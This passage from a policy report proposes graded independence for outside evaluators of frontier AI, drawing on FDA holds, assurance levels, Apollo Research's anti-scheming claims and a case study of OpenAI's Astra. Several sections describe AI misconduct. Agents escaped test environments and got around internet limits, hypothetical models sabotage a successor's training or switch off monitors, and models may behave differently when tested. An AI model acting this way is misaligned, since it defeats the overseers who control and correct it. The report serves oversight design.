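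The rules for such a hold could borrow most of their details from the FDA. The evaluator would name the limit the model had crossed or the evidence the developer had refused to supply. It would raise the problem with the developer first unless the danger was immediate, and would give written reasons within two days, since the 30 days the FDA allows would outlast the hold. The regulator would then lift the hold, extend it or replace it with a restriction, and the developer could appeal. If the regulator lifted the hold early, it would have to publish its reasons, so that it could not quietly side with the developer. If the regulator did nothing, the hold would expire after two weeks, and the evaluator could not impose another without new evidence.

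When a model already in use is put on hold, customers who depend on it for safety should keep some access, just as patients in a suspended trial can keep taking the drug if stopping would endanger them. A hospital that uses the model to read scans, for example, should be able to keep using it for that purpose or return to the previous version, while the developer stops selling the model to new customers. The hold should be stricter for internal use. The developer should disconnect the agents from the internet at once and preserve their records, which the evaluator and the regulator will need to decide what happens next.

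## How could the required independence be matched to the risk?

An AI evaluator should have more independence and authority when a model could do more harm and when people have less experience with it. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 has tables based on this principle, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Two proposals from 2026 supply parts of one. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit, and Apollo Research lists claims about a model that outside evaluators should try to disprove.

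### The AI assurance levels

The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe only what evaluators can see. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose also cover how long an audit lasts and how independent the auditors are.

| Level | Time | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, and a little internal information | Auditors declare conflicts of interest |
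| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Accredited auditors with cooling-off periods, several sources of income and published terms |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, and a right to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

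At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. They can discover that a model writes working attack code in standard tests, but they would miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, or a second model the company didn't disclose. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the version they examined is the one customers use. This lets them catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company could still hide an entire training run from them.

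AAL-3 should expose most concealment, because auditors could look into anything and would track how the company used its computing power. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. The paper suggests that governments might need AAL-4 to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

The paper roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. When the paper came out in January 2026, auditors had already reached AAL-1 in early pilots. It forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

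Current arrangements mix features of different levels. METR's work at Anthropic is continuous and unpaid, which are features of AAL-3, but METR cannot freely choose what to examine and no outside body inspects its work. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, long enough for AAL-2, but can interview only employees on an approved list.

An AAL indicates how far readers can trust an audit, but not which audit a model needs. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave that question open. Their lower levels also require both less access and less independence, so an auditor at AAL-1 may have weak evidence as well as ties to the company. IEC 61508 is better here because it gives even the least independent assessor full access to the evidence.

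### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. The proposal covers scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue goals that nobody intended.

A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to keep developing frontier AI safely. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. For each claim, the table adds an invented finding that would count against it.

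| Claim | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive for subversion | A training task rewarded the model for switching off a monitor |
| Strong tests and red-teaming suggest no tendency towards subversion | The model sabotages its successor's training in a realistic test |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Records show one confirmed attempt |
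| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Monitors miss an example that evaluators planted |

Apollo Research recommends a "training-run assessment" because evaluators cannot check the claim about training by testing the finished model. In this assessment, evaluators can examine saved checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, the model's attempts at those tasks, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

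The main advantage of this design is that the developer commits to a definite statement that a single counterexample can refute. An evaluator asked only whether a model is "safe" can give a vague answer that nobody can prove wrong.

But the claims need more precise wording. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had got around restrictions on internet access. An evaluator might call that subversion of a control, while the company might say the agents were only trying to finish their task. Cotra's objection that claims about losing control are too vague to verify applies here, so both sides should agree on examples of what would count as subversion before the evaluation begins.

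The claims also depend on one another. If monitors can't detect subversive reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence that the model never attempted subversion. Even a model that satisfies all four claims could help a criminal build a weapon. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point, and developers would need similar lists of claims about misuse and model theft.

### A scheme with three grades

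The scheme below is derived here, not taken from an existing standard or published proposal. The closest industry equivalent is a passage in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which suggests that outsiders may only need to confirm the developer's own work when a model is far from a dangerous threshold, but might also run their own tests when it is near or past one. However, the Forum is describing practice among its members, who judge for themselves how near their models are to a threshold.

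The scheme grades each step a developer takes with a model, such as training it, using it internally, updating it or releasing it. The grade depends on the harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and on whether the step is new. Here, a "severe incident" means one that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

| What the model could do without safeguards | Familiar step | New step |
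|---|---|---|
| **Limited:** give no substantial help in causing a severe incident | Grade 1 | Grade 1 |
| **Severe:** help a skilled person cause one | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
| **Extreme:** cause one by itself, or help an unskilled person do so | Grade 3 | Grade 3 |

The harm is greater in the bottom row because the number of skilled attackers would no longer limit the number of attacks. Models in that row need the strictest checks whether they are new or familiar, because a year without an accident is little evidence about the risk of a disaster that might happen once in 50 years.

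A step counts as new if any of these is true:

- The model beats the developer's previous best on an agreed set of general capability tests.
- The model gets new tools, can handle longer texts, or becomes available for customers to fine-tune.
- The developer has changed its safeguards or its training methods.
- Outsiders have found a way to get more out of the model or to get past its safeguards.

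Most of this list comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which treats similar events as reasons to test a model. The item on safeguards and training methods is adapted from the novelty factors in IEC 61508. IEC's draft doesn't specify how many factors must apply, but here one is enough.

The next table sets the minimum for each grade. The field in brackets is the one that each entry comes from.

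| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Internal unit with separate management (functional safety) | Outside organisation (functional safety) | Two outside organisations that the developer did not choose (AI auditing) |
| Financial | No pay that depends on the finding (industrial inspection) | Flat fee, fixed for several years (clinical trials) | Payment from a central fund (pollution auditing) |
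| Personal | No part in the work under review (functional safety) | No shares in the developer (clinical trials), and waiting periods between jobs (AI auditing) | The same, with a public review of conflicts by an outside firm (accounting) |
| Informational | All records of the step, and a right to rerun tests (functional safety) | Grey-box access, internal test results and staff interviews (AI auditing) | Continuous access like that of internal risk staff (bank supervision) |
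| Editorial | Written record that a regulator can read (clinical trials) | Public report with narrow redactions (AI auditing), and a full copy for a regulator (clinical trials) | The same, at least every quarter (AI auditing) |
| Authority | Advice (functional safety), and power to raise the grade (new) | Comply or explain (functional safety), and a two-week hold if a result crosses an agreed limit (drug regulation) | The same, and a licence for steps nobody can undo (aviation) |

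Grade 1 relies on the developer's own staff, so an outside evaluator should repeat a random fifth of their assessments, as engineering colleges did with pollution auditors' readings in Gujarat. At every grade, evaluators should get all the evidence relevant to their question. Grade 3 evaluators see more because they must judge how the whole company controls the model.

The quarterly reports are based on a recommendation by Charnock and colleagues, who also propose that the developer publish which of the evaluators' recommendations it will adopt and how. Developers could introduce most of Grade 2 by contract now, but the central fund, the holds and the licences need legislation.

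### A minor update

Suppose a developer adjusts a released model so that it gives shorter answers. The model could help a skilled attacker, so the possible harm is severe, but the update is Grade 1 because nothing on the novelty list applies. The internal unit reads the record of the change, reruns the main safety tests on the exact version customers will get, and files its conclusion.

An equally small change could need Grade 2. A developer that relaxes a filter because it blocks too many students' chemistry questions has changed a safeguard, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a change this modest can make a system much easier to misuse. An outside evaluator must therefore check whether the filter now lets through questions about making weapons. The grade determines who does the work, not how long it takes, so someone who already knows the model might need only two days.

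Small updates can also add up. The internal unit should compare each one with the last version that an outside organisation examined, not with the previous update. Otherwise a model could become much more dangerous through 20 updates that each looked harmless.

### A new flagship release

A new flagship model will normally outperform the developer's previous best model, so it needs at least Grade 2. The outside organisation should start evaluating checkpoints during training, while it can still agree with the developer on which results would trigger a hold.

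Suppose they agree on a limit for how often the model may break into well-defended practice networks. If the final version stays below the limit but the evaluator finds a new weakness in its safeguards, the developer must fix the weakness or publish its reasons for releasing the model anyway. If the model exceeds the limit, the release stops for two weeks while a regulator decides what to do. If the tests show that the model can carry out such attacks without human help, the evaluator moves it to Grade 3, and a second organisation joins the work.

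Letting anyone download a model's weights is a step nobody can undo, so at Grade 3 the developer would need a licence first.

### Internal use of OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

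OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

Astra belongs in the bottom row of the grid, so its internal use needs Grade 3. That grade should have applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the danger, rather than 25 days later, when OpenAI had confirmed it. Similarly, the FDA can stop a drug trial when it lacks the information to judge the risk.

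OpenAI responded sensibly in August. It paused some internal work, isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, secured the model's weights more tightly and monitored every run by an AI agent. It also said government agencies and safety groups would help test the model. But OpenAI's evaluation agents had recently escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, so its assurance that the new controls would work needed an independent check.

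Under Grade 3, two outside teams would have tried to defeat the isolation and confirmed that the monitoring covered every run. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so a team short of computing power has an obvious reason to switch some of the monitoring off. The outside teams would therefore have needed to keep checking. If an agent had reached the internet without permission, either outside team could have stopped the tests that day.

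OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November, almost 11 weeks after confirming that Astra was critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo. But its section on Astra's internal deployment fills less than one of its more than 70 pages, so the public learned little about the use that most needed outside scrutiny.

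### Grading without failure rates

Frontier models have no failure rates comparable to those behind a safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 4, a rarely used safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. To be 95% confident that a model did as well, evaluators would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

The scheme avoids this problem by grading what a model could do if its safeguards failed. IEC 61508 does much the same in the early phases of a project, when it bases the assessor's required independence on the consequences of an accident. Engineers can calculate how far an explosion would reach, but AI evaluators must infer a model's abilities from tests that may underestimate them. When the evidence falls between two rows of the grid, evaluators should use the more dangerous one.

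That is good enough for choosing an evaluator, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to use. A model that passes a Grade 3 evaluation has not met anything like the SIL 4 target, and nobody can say how much safer it is than one that passed at Grade 2.

### Developers that choose their own grade

OpenAI wrote the framework that defines a critical model, decided whether Astra met the definition, and was revising the framework at the same time. It gave Astra the highest rating, so it did not abuse this freedom. A company closer to bankruptcy, or further behind its rivals, might have given a lower one.

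The developer should therefore only propose a grade. An outside evaluator could raise it, and only a regulator could lower it again. Missing evidence should count against the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

These rules work only for models that evaluators know about. A developer could secretly train a dangerous model and never propose a grade for it. Auditors could detect this by accounting for all the company's computing power, but that is part of AAL-3 and is not yet possible. Until it is, the best protection is an employee who can privately tell an evaluator about the model.

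### Models that change faster than a drug trial

A clinical trial tests the same drug for years, so its evidence accumulates, whereas evidence about an AI model goes out of date as the developer changes the model, its tools and its safeguards. A monitoring committee that meets twice a year can protect patients in a trial, but an AI evaluator on that schedule might review a model at each meeting that the developer had already replaced.

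Brundage and colleagues would have auditors time each check according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each new release or serious incident as it happened, and use software to watch for changes in a model's everyday behaviour. They would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held. For instance, an evaluation of a model without web access would expire when the developer connected the model to the web.

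This largely answers the objection for released models. Internal systems can change every day, and the tools for automatically monitoring them are still immature, so embedded evaluators will sometimes check controls that staff changed that morning.

The comparison with clinical trials is also limited because AI evaluators sometimes have no control group. A trial's monitoring committee can compare patients on the drug with patients on placebo. AI evaluators can make similar comparisons for some questions, such as whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, but not for whether a company will lose control of its agents.

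### The shortage of evaluators

METR and Apollo Research each assign six people to one developer. If six developers each had a Grade 3 model, assigning two teams of that size to each developer would require 72 people, about twice METR's staff.

Funding need not be an obstacle. If each team cost $5 million a year, the 12 teams would cost $60 million. If the six developers each released four flagship models a year, and evaluating each model cost $1 million, that would add $24 million, for a total of $84 million. Under Koivula and Tlaie's estimates, a levy on six companies would raise between $60 million and $300 million.

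Training the people will take longer. For the first year or two, one outside organisation at each Grade 3 developer would be a reasonable compromise, with a second reading its draft reports. Using internal staff for Grade 1 also frees outsiders for the work that needs them most.

The European code's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is too generous for Grade 3. A developer without an evaluator should keep the model disconnected from the internet and limit its use to a small group of staff until it finds one. The cost of doing this would give the developer a good reason to help pay for training new evaluators.

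### Models that behave differently in a test

Functional safety and clinical trials both depend on the fact that a shutdown valve or a drug does not work better because someone is testing it. An AI model may recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do, and making the evaluator more independent does not make this easier to detect.

The best reply is to use evidence that does not come from tests. Training records can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, and records of internal use show what the model did during real work. Evaluators with white-box access can also check the model's internal calculations for signs that it has recognised a test. Apollo's claims cover the first two kinds of evidence, which is a strong reason to build them into Grades 2 and 3.

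But much of this evidence is useful only if people can follow the model's reasoning, which is getting harder. According to InfoQ, Astra's system card reports a substantial decline in how well monitors can use its chain of thought. If the trend continues, developers won't be able to show that they would detect subversive reasoning, and a clean record of internal use will be much weaker evidence.

No grade of independence solves this problem. Until better methods exist, a developer that cannot show it would detect a model's subversive reasoning should restrict that model's tools and network access, even if the model has passed every test.
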